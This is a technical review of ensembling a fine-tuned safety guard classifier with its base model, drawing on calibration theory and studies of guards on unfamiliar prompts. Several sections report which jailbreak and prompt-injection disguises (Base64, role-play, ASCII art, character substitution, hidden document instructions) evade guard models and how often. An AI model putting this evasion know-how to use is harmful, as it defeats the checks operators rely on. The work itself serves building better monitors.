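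Kumar and colleagues analyse unfamiliar data by distinguishing lasting cues, which predict the label everywhere, from spurious ones, which predict it only in the training data. They assume the standard model relies on spurious cues and the robust model on lasting ones.

One pairing that Kumar and colleagues tested closely resembles a tuned guard and its base model. The standard member was a fine-tuned version of CLIP, a model that labels an image by matching it to short text descriptions, and the robust member was the original CLIP. In the case of a guard, if nearly all the attacks in the adapter's training data used role-play and the harmless prompts were mostly plain questions from customers, role-play would be a spurious cue.

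In the mildest kind of change, the spurious cue is missing. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to recognise bears by the shaggy mane of the sloth bear and is then shown polar bears. They define the standard model, here the tuned one, as having logits of zero in this case, which for a guard means a score of 0.5. The summed logits then equal the base model's logit, so the ensemble makes the same decisions as the base model, while the tuned model alone does no better than chance. An ordinary mean of the scores matches the base model's decisions only at a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, an attack that the base model scores at 0.85 would have a mean of 0.675 and get through.

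A guard's tuned model probably would not score 0.5 in this situation. Most harmless prompts contain no sign of an attack, so an adapter may well learn to treat the absence of such signs as evidence of safety. It would then give an attack without role-play a low score. The new attack in the worked example had no role-play and received a calibrated tuned score of 0.119, and the average missed it.

Cues can also be suppressed, meaning they still point the right way but less reliably. Kumar and colleagues represent this by making both models overconfident by the same factor. If the true log-odds are half of what each model's logits imply, halving both logits would restore calibration. Halving doesn't change the sign of their sum, so the ensemble's decisions at a threshold of 0.5 are still the best available. This result requires the factor to be the same for both models, but Kumar and colleagues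 measured a larger calibration error for the standard models on unfamiliar data, which suggests that the factors often differ.

Under the second proposition, the ensemble is at least as accurate as either model on data with any mixture of missing and suppressed cues. This fits the measured results on natural shifts, such as photographs from new places, where the ensemble usually matched or beat both models.

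Their third proposition covers reversed cues. In one of their datasets, the task is to spot toxic comments, and comments that mention a Christian identity are mostly harmless in the training data and toxic in the test data. Suppose a cue has reversed in this way, and the base model has a gap of 1 for some prompt while the tuned model has a gap of −2. The sum is −1, so the ensemble allows the prompt. But because the cue has reversed, the tuned model's −2 is really a sign of danger. Both gaps therefore indicate an unsafe prompt, and the base model was right to flag it.

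The same reasoning applies to every such disagreement. The base model is more likely to be right when the ensemble disagrees with it, while the ensemble is more likely to be right when it disagrees with the tuned model. Averaging is therefore more accurate than running the tuned model alone, but less accurate than running the base model alone.

An attacker can deliberately reverse a cue, for instance by phrasing a harmful request as the kind of polite customer question that the adapter has learned to pass. Reversed cues are probably more common for a guard than for a wildlife camera, because animals don't deliberately evade classification.

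Both propositions about unfamiliar data also assume that the share of each label stays the same. This may not hold in practice, because the share of attacks in live traffic varies and is unlikely to match the share in the calibration data. Kumar and colleagues warn that if the label shares change substantially, the ensemble can do worse than the robust model.

The base model also may not be the more robust of the two. Nobody trained it to ignore misleading cues in safety judgments. It has never seen the adapter's training data, but it may rely on misleading cues of its own. For example, a base model that reacts to alarming words could flag a programmer who asks how to kill a process, while the tuned model has learned that the question is harmless. On prompts like that, the tuned model's score corrects the base model's, rather than the reverse.

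### Two models that share most of their weights

The independence assumption is hard to defend for a model and its own adapter. The tuned model's logit gap can always be written as

z_tuned = z_base + c

where c is the change that the adapter makes on that prompt. Suppose that, among prompts with the same label, c varies as much as z_base and is unrelated to it. The two models' gaps would then have a correlation of 0.71. For the correlation to be zero, the adapter would have to cancel out the base model's variation entirely. That could happen if the base model's judgments were worthless, but then there would be no reason to average them in.

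Other language models also tend to make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. For a Llama model that handles images and a related text-only model, the figure was 97%. On a leaderboard with 349 models, this agreement was about 8 percentage points higher for models that shared an architecture.

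These percentages don't apply directly to a guard, which has only two labels. Two guards that are both wrong always give the same answer, so the relevant measure is how often both are wrong on the same prompt. But if related models choose the same wrong option out of three, their mistakes probably have the same cause, and models whose mistakes share causes will also tend to fail on the same prompts.

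Some evidence points the other way. Using heat maps, Lin and colleagues found that the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of CLIP relied on different parts of an image. The model they made by averaging the two versions' weights was also right about many images that both versions got wrong.

The explanation for how averaging corrects images that both models get wrong requires at least three labels. Suppose the true label is "dog", and one model gives 0.4 to dog and 0.6 to cow while the other gives 0.4 to dog and 0.6 to camel. Both are wrong, but their average is right because it gives 0.4 to dog and only 0.3 to each of the others. With only "safe" and "unsafe", two models that are both wrong favor the same wrong label, and so does their average. A guard that averages these scores therefore can't get this part of the benefit that researchers have found in image ensembles.

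Averaging can still help, because the Brier identity holds however closely the models are related, but the shared weights limit D. The two models that score every prompt 0.2 or 0.8 each have a Brier score of 0.16. If their evidence is independent, they disagree on 32% of prompts, D is about 0.115, and the average scores 0.131. If they disagree on only 10% of prompts, D is 0.036 and the average scores 0.151, so about two thirds of the gain is lost. The gain for a service therefore depends on how much its own two models disagree on unfamiliar prompts, which varies with the adapter and has to be measured.

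### Why the average is underconfident

Even when both members are perfectly calibrated, their average generally isn't. In *Combining probability forecasts*, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated if it gives each forecast some weight. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning its probabilities stay too close to the middle.

For two equally weighted scores, the Brier identity gives a short proof. If a calibrated model scores a group of prompts at s, a share s of them are unsafe, and their mean squared error is s(1 − s). Anyone who knows the scores can therefore work out the Brier score that a calibrated model should have. For the average of two calibrated models, this calculation gives

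(B_tuned + B_base)/2 + D/4

The formula for the average's actual Brier score subtracts D/4 instead of adding it, so the average's scores imply D/2 more error than it actually makes. The two figures match only if D is zero, meaning the models agree on every prompt. Disagreement between the models therefore makes the average both more accurate and underconfident. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) derives the same relationship between implied and actual error for a much wider class of forecasts.

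For example, when the two models that score 0.2 or 0.8 both give 0.8 on independent evidence, 94% of those prompts are unsafe, but the mean is still 0.8. A second piece of evidence that agrees with the first should raise the probability, but a mean can't go above the higher of its two inputs.

Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to recalibrate the average by passing it through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. When both are 1, the scores don't change. When they are equal and greater than 1, the curve pushes scores away from 0.5. For example, setting both to 3 turns 0.8 into 0.94 and 0.2 into 0.06, and leaves 0.5 where it is. This is almost exactly the right correction for the two independent models, and it improves their average's Brier score from 0.131 to 0.118.

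The right amount of correction depends on how much the models' evidence overlaps. Two identical calibrated models need none, since their average equals either one. A base model and its adapter probably fall between identical and independent, so a service would have to fit α and β on labelled prompts rather than assume values. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) notes that the same curve can also recalibrate a single forecast.

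Like a temperature applied after averaging, this recalibration doesn't change the ranking of prompts, so it doesn't affect a service that sets its threshold by false positive rate. It matters when a service treats the score as a probability, for example by blocking every prompt that is at least 90% likely to be unsafe. With the uncorrected mean, that rule would let through prompts that both independent models scored at 0.8, although 94% of them are unsafe.

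A correction fitted on familiar prompts may also be too strong for unfamiliar ones. The models that Kumar and colleagues calibrated were no longer calibrated on unfamiliar data, where fine-tuned models tend to be overconfident. The average's underconfidence offsets some of that overconfidence, but recalibrating on familiar prompts removes the offset. A service that uses its scores as probabilities should therefore check the recalibrated scores on at least one set of prompts unlike the adapter's training data.

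## Experiments on tuned and untuned models outside safety

The largest test of calibrated averaging is in the same paper as the propositions about reversed and missing cues. Kumar and colleagues used fourteen test sets of unfamiliar data, twelve of images or satellite readings and two of text, each with a standard model and a robust one. Eleven involve natural shifts. For example, models trained to classify land from satellite data outside Africa have to classify land in Africa, and models trained on sketches have to label photographs.

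This table gives the average accuracy for the natural shifts:

| | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust model | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Calibrated average | 90.3% | 74.5% |

The calibrated average matched or beat both members on eight of the nine familiar test sets and ten of the eleven unfamiliar ones. Its 2.2-point gain over the robust model on unfamiliar data somewhat overstates the benefit of averaging. Nearly half of that gain comes from one test set, ImageNetV2, where the robust model was the weaker member (61.9% versus 71.5%). Compared with the better member on each test set, the gain is about 1.3 points.

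Most of these tasks have many labels, so averaging can correct mistakes that both models make, which it can't do for a guard with only two labels. Only two of the natural shifts have two labels, one for detecting cropland in satellite images and one for labeling portraits as male or female. The average beat the better member by 1.5 points on the first and 1.3 on the second, with reported uncertainties of up to 1.2 points. These modest gains are the most relevant results here for a guard.

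The pairs of models also differ from a base model and its adapter. Only three of the eleven natural shifts pair an untuned model with a fine-tuned one. In four others, the robust model is a pretrained network with a newly trained final layer. In the remaining four, both models were fully trained on the task using different methods.

### Tests with reversed cues

Kumar and colleagues also used three test sets in which a misleading cue reverses. In the first, water birds mostly appear against water in the training photos, and the test focuses on birds against the wrong background. In the second, the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" no longer signal contradiction. The third is the set of toxic comments that mention a Christian identity. They report accuracy on the worst-scoring group in each test, such as land birds over water.

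| Test | Standard | Robust | Average, uncalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 60.4% | 88.1% | 66.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.5% | 77.4% | 72.4% |
| Toxic comments | 56.8% | 84.2% | 76.0% |

The ensemble always scores between its members, as the theory predicts. Calibration raised its score but didn't change the order. The published averages imply an increase from about 72% to about 75% across the three tests, compared with 83% for the robust models.

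Classifying toxic comments is the closest of these tasks to safety classification. The uncalibrated average was 90.4% accurate on familiar comments, 2.4 points below the standard model, but it scored 19 points higher than that model on the worst-scoring group. That would be a good tradeoff for many services, although the robust model alone did even better on that group.

However, the robust model had trained on toxic comments too, with extra weight on the groups it was getting wrong. A guard's base model has no such training, so it may not resist a reversed cue nearly as well.

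### Which parts of the method mattered

Across all fourteen test sets, calibrating the models before averaging them raised accuracy on unfamiliar data from 73.1% to 74.7%. About half of the gain came from the three tests with reversed cues, and a third came from the test that moved from sketches to photographs. On the other ten test sets, calibration added only about 0.4 points on average.

The sketch models were badly calibrated to begin with. The standard one had a calibration error of 8.5% on familiar data, compared with 1.0% to 1.5% for the standard models on four other datasets. Guard models can be even worse calibrated (WildGuard's error is 14.4 points), so calibration may matter more for them than it did in most of these tests.

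Averaging calibrated logits instead of calibrated probabilities lowered accuracy on the photographs from 86.1% to 84.4%. On the six other datasets with repeated runs, the two rules' accuracies were within half a point of each other. As noted earlier, the choice makes no difference for a guard that blocks at 0.5.

Choosing the weights by accuracy on familiar data did more harm, giving 72.1% on unfamiliar data, compared with 74.7% for equal weights with calibration. The biggest drop was on the toxic comments, from 76.0% with equal weights on the uncalibrated logits to 60.3% with the chosen weights. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of everyday objects, accuracy fell from 73.1% to 64.7%. But on the bird photos the chosen weights gave 88.1%, compared with 66.9% for equal weights, because there the robust model was also more accurate on familiar photos.

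To check whether mixing model types mattered, Kumar and colleagues also averaged pairs of the same type, either two robust models or two standard ones, on six datasets. On unfamiliar data, the robust pair reached 76.2%, close to the mixed pair's 76.5%, while the standard pair reached only 68.8%. On familiar data, the mixed pair scored highest at 91.8%, compared with 90.7% for the standard pair and 89.7% for the robust pair. So the standard model contributed mostly on familiar data. If the same holds for a guard, adding the tuned model to the base model would do little for unfamiliar prompts, and averaging would mainly preserve accuracy on familiar ones.

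They also compared averaging with self-training, which trains one model on another model's guesses about unlabelled examples. On unfamiliar data, averaging and self-training scored 91.3% and 90.6% on cropland, 60.8% and 61.0% on land types, and 77.6% and 78.7% on portraits. These results are close enough that the choice could depend on practical needs. Self-training requires a large supply of unlabelled data, but it leaves only one model to run.

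### CLIP and its fine-tuned version

In these experiments, the closest match to a base model and its tuned version is the original CLIP and a fine-tuned copy. The original is called zero-shot because it has had no training on the task. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 categories, makes it better at classifying those photos and often worse at classifying other kinds of image.

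Kumar and colleagues averaged the outputs of zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights instead, using WiSE-FT, the method described earlier. *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) lists WiSE-FT results for the same size of CLIP that Kumar and colleagues used, so the two methods can be roughly compared. In the table, the first fine-tuned column goes with the output average and the second with the weight average. All figures are percentages, and the output averages are uncalibrated.

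| Test images | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned (1) | Outputs averaged | Fine-tuned (2) | Weights averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.4 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 80.7 | 81.7 |
| ImageNetV2 | 61.9 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 70.4 | 72.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.5 | 52.4 | 77.5 | 64.0 | 78.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.2 | 40.5 | 52.0 | 45.1 | 53.9 |

Fine-tuning lowered the first model's ImageNet-R score by 25 points, and averaging its outputs with the zero-shot model's recovered the full loss. On the other three test sets, the average beat both models. Averaging weights did slightly better on the last two rows, but the fine-tuned model it started from was less damaged. The table therefore shows that both methods can undo most of the harm, but not that averaging weights is better.

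In one experiment, Wortsman and colleagues trained only the final layer of a larger CLIP model. Averaging the weights then amounts to averaging the logits, so the experiment directly tests averaging an untuned model's outputs with those of its tuned version. Across five shifted test sets, the zero-shot model averaged 73.4%, the tuned one 72.6% and the equal-weight average 75.9%. On ImageNet, the average scored 83.7%, 1.5 points below the tuned model. When they fine-tuned all the layers, the model with equally averaged weights beat the tuned one, scoring 86.8% compared with 86.2% on ImageNet and 76.9% compared with 68.6% on the shifted images. They report that averaging outputs could also ease the trade-off between accuracy on ImageNet and on shifted images in this case, even without calibration.

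Differences in the models' confidence partly explain this. Wortsman and colleagues measured confidence as the gap between a model's two highest outputs. The model with the tuned final layer was more confident on ImageNet, and the zero-shot model was generally more confident on shifted images. When the two disagreed, the average therefore tended to match the prediction of the model that was better on that kind of image.

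A fine-tuned guard may be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, as fine-tuned models often are. A service can check for this without labels by comparing the sizes of the two models' calibrated logit gaps on new kinds of prompt. Even if the tuned model's gaps are larger, averaging could still help. On the African land data in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, the standard model was 6 points more confident than the robust one and about 5 points less accurate, yet the average of the two was slightly more accurate than either.

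Averaging can help even when the base model is inaccurate on its own. On two collections of satellite and wildlife images, zero-shot CLIP was less than 30% accurate, but averaging its weights with the tuned model's still improved accuracy on shifted images by 3.5 and 6.2 points. Those tasks have many categories, so 30% is far better than guessing. A base model that is barely better than guessing at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones is less likely to help.

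Kim and colleagues tried the same idea with adapters that are small linear layers inserted into CLIP, not LoRA adapters. Scaling these down also moves the model part of the way back to its base. At full strength, a basic version of the adapter averaged 47.7% on five shifted test sets, a point below the untuned model. Scaling it down raised this to 53.5%, with a slight loss on ImageNet. This supports trying a partial-strength adapter as an alternative to averaging that takes less compute, but Kim and colleagues did not compare it with averaging the outputs of the same two models.

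All of these results are for images. For text generation, Wortsman and colleagues cite work by Hewitt and colleagues, who used averaged outputs to ease similar trade-offs in fine-tuned language models. Hewitt and colleagues also trained a single model to imitate the average, which would avoid the second pass, but the average mostly did better.

### Five adapters on chest X-rays

Other researchers have proposed averaging several LoRA adapters to get better-calibrated predictions with little compute. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, tested this on MedGemma, a 4-billion-parameter medical model that reads images and text. The model answered yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether a scan shows fluid around the lungs. They computed the model's score from the logits of "Yes" and "No", with the same formula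 a guard uses for "unsafe" and "safe".

They trained five adapters that differed only in random seed and averaged their probabilities with equal weights. The familiar X-rays come from the same collection as the training data, and the unfamiliar ones from a different site.

| | Familiar X-rays | New site |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 84.7% | 78.7% |
| Single adapter | 80.6% | 91.4% |
| Average of five adapters | 85.7% | 72.6% |

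At the new site, the average was almost 19 points worse than the single adapter and 6 points worse than the base model. The immediate cause was that some adapters did very poorly there, with individual accuracies ranging from 52% to 92%.

The Brier scores suggest how poor the other adapters were at the new site. An average's Brier score can't be worse than the mean of its members' scores, and the five-adapter average scored 0.176. The single adapter scored 0.075. If it is one of the five, as the paper's description implies, the other four must have had a mean score of at least 0.201, which is worse than the base model's 0.174. So the average scored poorly because it combined one very good adapter with four that were, on average, worse than no adapter.

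This also makes the comparison with a single adapter less unfavorable than it looks. The 91.4% is close to the top of the range, and a hospital that trained one adapter with an arbitrary seed could have got the one that scored 52%. The hospital could not easily have predicted this from accuracy on familiar X-rays, where the five adapters ranged only from 77.6% to 87.2%. Wortsman and colleagues found the same problem with CLIP, where two learning rates gave results within 0.3 points of each other on ImageNet but up to 8 points apart on shifted images.

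On familiar X-rays, where none of the adapters was so poor, the average scored higher than the single adapter but still below the best of the five. That test had only 196 questions, and some of its images were also in the training data.

The base model did better on familiar X-rays and the adapter did better at the new site, the opposite of the pattern that makes averaging attractive for a guard. Another adapter, which covered all 34 layers of the model's language network instead of five, reached only 66.2% at the new site. So whether the base model or the tuned one does better on unfamiliar inputs can depend on how the adapter was built.

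Sadanandan and Behzadan did not average the base model with an adapter, but their Brier scores can be used to work out when an equal average would have beaten the adapter alone. D, the mean squared difference between the two models' safety scores in the earlier formula, has to be more than twice the gap between their Brier scores. On familiar X-rays, the base model scored 0.144 and the single adapter 0.127, so D had to exceed 0.034. The safety scores would then typically differ by about 0.18, which is plausible. At the new site, D had to exceed 0.198, and the largest value possible with the two Brier scores there is 0.249, so an equal average would probably have been worse than the adapter alone.

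A temperature cut the single adapter's calibration error at the new site from 11.1% to 3.6%. For the five-adapter average, the researchers neither calibrated the members separately nor weighted them, and they caution that their result applies only to this plain form of averaging and to one change of site. Calibration might have reduced the influence of the worst adapters, but a temperature fitted on familiar X-rays would have reflected their accuracy on those X-rays, which was much higher than 52%.

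### Falling back to the base model

A service could also test its adapter against the base model and use only the one that performs better. Nguyen, Jawhar and Chesneau (2026), in *TFM-Retouche*, do this for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Their adapter makes small corrections to the input without changing the model's weights. After training, they score the model with and without the adapter on held-out data, using the measure that matters in deployment. They switch the adapter off for that dataset unless it improves the result by at least 0.5%.

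The check mattered more than the training. It rejected the adapter in 32.3% of 4,488 training runs on 51 datasets. The adapted model beat the base model on 61% of datasets with the check and 39% without it. Nguyen and colleagues also tested untrained adapters with random weights. With the check, these beat trained adapters without it on 65% of datasets.

In the same check on 36 classification datasets, LoRA adapters beat the base model only 42% of the time. An adapter can therefore pass the check on held-out data and still do worse than the base model on test data, even when both sets of data come from the same source.

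The risk is greater when the inputs change, because a model that does better on familiar data may do worse elsewhere. On ImageNet photos, the check would have led to choosing Kumar and colleagues' fine-tuned CLIP over the zero-shot model, even though the fine-tuned model scored 25 points lower on ImageNet-R. On familiar X-rays, the check would have led to choosing the base model, even though the adapter was almost 13 points better at the new site. Averaging avoids relying on a single model, but bad members can outweigh a good one, as happened with the five adapters.

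For a guard, a check on familiar prompts would nearly always favour the tuned model, since fine-tuning helps most on those prompts. The check would still catch a failed training run, so a service could use it to discard poor adapters before averaging. To learn how the models handle new attacks, the service would need to keep at least one type of attack out of the adapter's training data and include it in the check.

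## Tests of single safety classifiers on unfamiliar inputs

Keeping the base model's score can help on unfamiliar prompts only if the base model and the tuned model make different mistakes there. Their scores must also keep roughly the same meaning when the prompts change, because a score that falls near 0 can cancel a correct score from the other model. No published study seems to have checked either condition for a safety classifier and its own base model. Some papers test trained classifiers and prompted general-purpose models on the same prompts, and others track what happens to a single classifier's scores and threshold on new kinds of input.

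### Trained classifiers and a prompted model

Alderete and colleagues ran the most controlled of these comparisons. They trained two models of 400 million parameters on 29,095 user prompts from Aegis 2.0. One is an encoder, which interprets each word using the text on both sides of it, and the other is a decoder, the usual kind of language model, which processes text from left to right. They trained some versions with LoRA and others with full fine-tuning, and repeated most of them with 15 random seeds. They compared these models with the prompted Ministral 3 8B Instruct described earlier.

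Three of the test sets came from other sources. WildJailbreak is a synthetic mix of harmful and harmless prompts, about 60% of them written in the style of a jailbreak. ToxicChat contains prompts from real chatbot users. OR-Bench consists mainly of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The table's first three columns give balanced accuracy, and the last gives the share of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that each classifier flagged.

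| | Aegis 2.0 (familiar) | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | OR-Bench, wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, LoRA | 78.0% | 54.5% | 75.4% | 61.7% |
| Decoder, full fine-tuning | 80.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% | 53.3% |
| Encoder, LoRA | 82.6% | 63.8% | 79.1% | 37.9% |
| Encoder, full fine-tuning | 84.6% | 69.6% | 82.4% | 27.1% |
| Prompted 8B model | 78.9% | 77.9% | 84.0% | 2.6% |

In the last row, the 8B model's verdict comes from its logits. Its written verdict scored 76.8% on the familiar prompts, below every trained classifier. The order reversed on WildJailbreak, where the 8B model led by the 8 to 23 points mentioned earlier. The trained classifiers, including some not in the table, falsely flagged 27% to 66% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, compared with 2% to 3% for the 8B model. The 8B model also flagged more of OR-Bench's 655 toxic prompts, about 95% compared with 72% to 93% for the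 trained classifiers, so leniency doesn't explain its low false alarm rate.

The fully fine-tuned encoder was well tuned from the start and still trailed the 8B model by 8 points on WildJailbreak, so LoRA is not the main cause of the gap. LoRA's own weakness came partly from a learning rate that was too high. At a quarter of the original rate, the LoRA encoder matched the fully fine-tuned one on familiar prompts (84.4% and 84.1%), and the standard deviation across seeds fell from 2.0 points to 0.7. The wide spread between LoRA runs mentioned earlier was therefore probably mostly a tuning problem.

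Changing the training examples helped much more. Alderete and colleagues trained the decoder to write its verdict and then a one-sentence reason. With LoRA, this raised balanced accuracy on WildJailbreak from 55.7% to 69.0% and cut false alarms on OR-Bench from 66.0% to 29.1%. Because the verdict comes first, a service could stop the model there without extra computation for each prompt. The result still trailed the 8B model by about 9 points on WildJailbreak. Even so, training a better adapter might give a service some of the benefit it hopes to get from averaging.

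### Why a new threshold would not close the gap

A classifier that flags too many harmless prompts may simply have too low a threshold. AUROC can help rule this out because it depends only on the order of the scores.

| AUROC | Aegis 2.0 (familiar) | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, LoRA | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Encoder, LoRA | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
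| Encoder, full fine-tuning | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Prompted 8B model | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

On every unfamiliar set, the trained classifiers ranked more harmless prompts above harmful ones than the 8B model did, and moving the threshold can't correct these errors. On WildJailbreak, the LoRA decoder ranked prompts not much better than a random order would.

A classifier with a lower AUROC isn't necessarily worse at the threshold a service would use, because AUROC averages over all thresholds. Alderete and colleagues therefore set each classifier's threshold to match the 8B model's recall on each test set. The trained classifiers then flagged 20% to 50% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, compared with 5% for the 8B model. On OR-Bench they flagged 30% to 87%, compared with 3%. The difference on ToxicChat was smaller and depended on how the researchers counted the 8B model's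 answers that named neither label.

In these tests, one model could often correct the other. The LoRA encoder flagged 37.9% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts and the 8B model flagged 2.6%, so on at least 35% of them the encoder was wrong and the 8B model was right. Averaging the scores would release those prompts if the 8B model's scores were low enough, but using the 8B model alone would release them more reliably. The reason to average is that the trained classifiers did better on familiar prompts, and a service can't tell in advance which kind it will receive.

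The 8B model, though, is not the trained classifiers' base model. It is much larger, comes from a different family, and may have seen the test sets during pretraining. The classifiers' actual base models had balanced accuracies of 51% and 47% on WildJailbreak, which is no better than guessing, so averaging in their scores would mostly add noise. Alderete and colleagues also did not combine the scores of any two models. An adapter trained on the 8B model would start from a model that already classifies unfamiliar prompts well, and it might keep much of that ability. In that case, the tuned model would lose less accuracy than these small classifiers did, and averaging in the base model's scores would have fewer errors to correct.

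### Harmful requests and requests that look like attacks

On a fourth test set of forum posts, Alderete and colleagues found no such gap. The trained classifiers ranked the posts as well as the 8B model or slightly better. The labels in this set record whether a post is a jailbreak template, not whether it asks for anything harmful. About a third of the posts also appear in the training data, which may partly explain the result. The classifiers may also have learned what attacks look like from training on them.

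*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a larger benchmark, supports that explanation. It covers 33 systems from 17 developers, including models built for safety and general-purpose models given a moderation prompt. The two groups performed similarly on plainly worded requests. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a trained guard, caught 94.9% of harmful prompts and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones. OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5%, with a false positive rate of 0.3%.

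To test classifiers on jailbreaks, Waibl and colleagues took 720 requests, 100 of them harmless, and disguised each one in several ways, such as encoding it in Base64, translating it into a language with little training data, or setting it in a role-play. They combined these prompts with three other jailbreak collections. Disguised harmless requests still counted as harmless, and on such prompts the median false positive rate was 50.4% for five dedicated attack detectors and 14.2% for the general-purpose models. Lakera Guard, the detector with the highest recall, caught 95.3% of the harmful prompts but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. These figures come from a single run.

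Whether all of those are errors depends on what the classifier is meant to detect. A company might reasonably want to know that someone is sending its chatbot Base64, whatever the decoded text says. So the two groups differ partly because they are trying to detect different things, and the scores in an average could easily have the same problem. Suppose a service asks its base model whether a user's message is harmful, but trained its adapter on examples labelled as jailbreaks or not. The two scores then estimate different things, and a mean of 0.5 has no clear interpretation. The base model's prompt should describe the same policy that the adapter's labels follow.

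The results for prompt injection may reflect the same mismatch. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in text the model is given to process, such as an email to summarise. The dedicated detector PIGuard caught 92.1% of these with a false positive rate of 0.3%, while no general-purpose model caught more than 69.2%. But Waibl and colleagues asked the general-purpose models about harm rather than injection, and suggest that a better prompt might narrow the gap.

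Some attacks get past both groups. On prompts that spelled out words in ASCII art, median recall was 43.1% for the dedicated detectors and 10.1% for the general-purpose models. Only two of the 19 systems caught at least half of these prompts, and both also flagged most of the harmless prompts in the same style.

In Waibl and colleagues' first run, a small Mistral model had the highest recall by a wide margin, at about 97%, but another Mistral model had written some of the harmful prompts. After a different model paraphrased those prompts, the small model's recall dropped to 94%, while no other system's recall changed much. A service that generates test prompts with a relative of its base model may therefore overrate both the base model and its tuned version.

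### Attacks from sources left out of training

In these comparisons, the trained and prompted models differ in more than their training. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained all but one of their classifiers on the same four collections of jailbreak data and tested them on five others. Some of the classifiers only count words or short strings of letters, so they can run without a graphics processor. Two others are language models tuned with LoRA.

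| Recall | Familiar sources | Sources left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Five word- and letter-counting classifiers | 94–96% | 6–27% |
| DeBERTa-v3, LoRA | 95.5% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, LoRA | 97.1% | 66.5% |
| Mamba-130M | 95.6% | 97.5% |

Scores on the familiar test set are almost no help in predicting those in the last column. When Gemma was trained on a random mix of all nine collections, its F1 on the five new ones was 0.997 instead of 0.795. F1 combines recall with the share of flagged prompts that are really attacks. The mix probably included some of the test prompts, so the difference overstates what extra variety in training would achieve.

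Mamba-130M, a small language model with a different architecture, looks like the exception. However, it was trained separately on about a million safety examples, so the same sources may not have been new to it. Its false positives are also a concern. The new collections contain 3,196 attacks but only 100 harmless prompts, and the published accuracy and recall imply that Mamba flagged about 40 of the harmless prompts, compared with 20 to 25 for Gemma.

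Majhi and colleagues also measured how far two classifiers' errors overlap, which few other papers do. On familiar prompts, a word-counting classifier and Mamba, a neural network, were each wrong about 4% of the time, and 23% of their errors overlapped. If the 23% is a share of all the prompts that either classifier got wrong, both were wrong on about 1.5% of prompts. Unrelated errors would coincide on only 0.16% of prompts, or about 2% of those that either got wrong. The errors are therefore strongly related, so the researchers are only partly right that the two classifiers fail on different inputs. Combining them could still help, since always siding with the right classifier would cut the error rate from 4% to 1.5%. However, a base model and its adapter have much more in common than these two, and the study did not measure the overlap on unfamiliar sources.

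The simple classifiers did better, however, on prompts with altered characters. Majhi and colleagues replaced some letters with digits, introduced typing errors and inserted invisible characters. Gemma's recall fell from 97.1% to 55.7%, while the best counting classifier still caught 94.2%. Small changes in spelling can produce very different tokens for a language model. Alderete and colleagues found a similar drop when they put familiar prompts in capitals, which lowered the LoRA encoder's balanced accuracy from 82.6% to 69.0%. A base model splits text into the same tokens as its tuned version, so it may well fail on the same prompts.

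### Missed attacks with scores near zero

When one model would catch an attack that the other misses, the average still depends on how low the other model's score is. In 2024, Liu and colleagues reported that guard models were overconfident and that their calibration got worse under jailbreak attacks. Two later papers look specifically at the scores of missed attacks.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three small detectors for prompt injection, one from ProtectAI and two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. For each, Biswas set a threshold that flagged 1% of 399 harmless prompts, then kept it fixed while changing the test data. He also tested a prompted general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a score taken from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", much as a service would score its base model. The hardest test used 150 documents containing a hidden instruction that is not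 harmful in itself, such as an order to reply in emoji or in another language. These are labeled "hijacks" in the table.

| Detector | Direct attacks missed | Hijacks missed | AUROC on hijacks | Mean score of hijacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 54.8% | 69.3% | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 53.2% | 69.3% | 0.63 | 0.003 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 83.7% | 96.7% | 0.59 | 0.005 |
| Prompted Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2% | 80.5% | 0.91 | 0.008 |

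Biswas emphasises a measure he calls severity, which is 1 minus the mean score of the attacks a detector misses. It stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and test where he could estimate it. These values are less informative than they seem, because the three trained detectors had thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028. Any attack they missed scored below 0.028, so their severity could not have been lower than 0.97. The thresholds don't limit the mean score of all the hijacks, caught or missed, and that is also very low.

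An ordinary calibration check can miss such scores. In another of his tests, 60 documents contained scams or misinformation and 778 were clean. The larger Prompt Guard had an expected calibration error of 0.062, which looks good, but its mean score on the 60 attacks was only about 0.09. A guard that scored every document 0 would have had an error of 0.072, because only about 7% of the documents contained an attack. When attacks are this rare, a service has to measure calibration on them separately.

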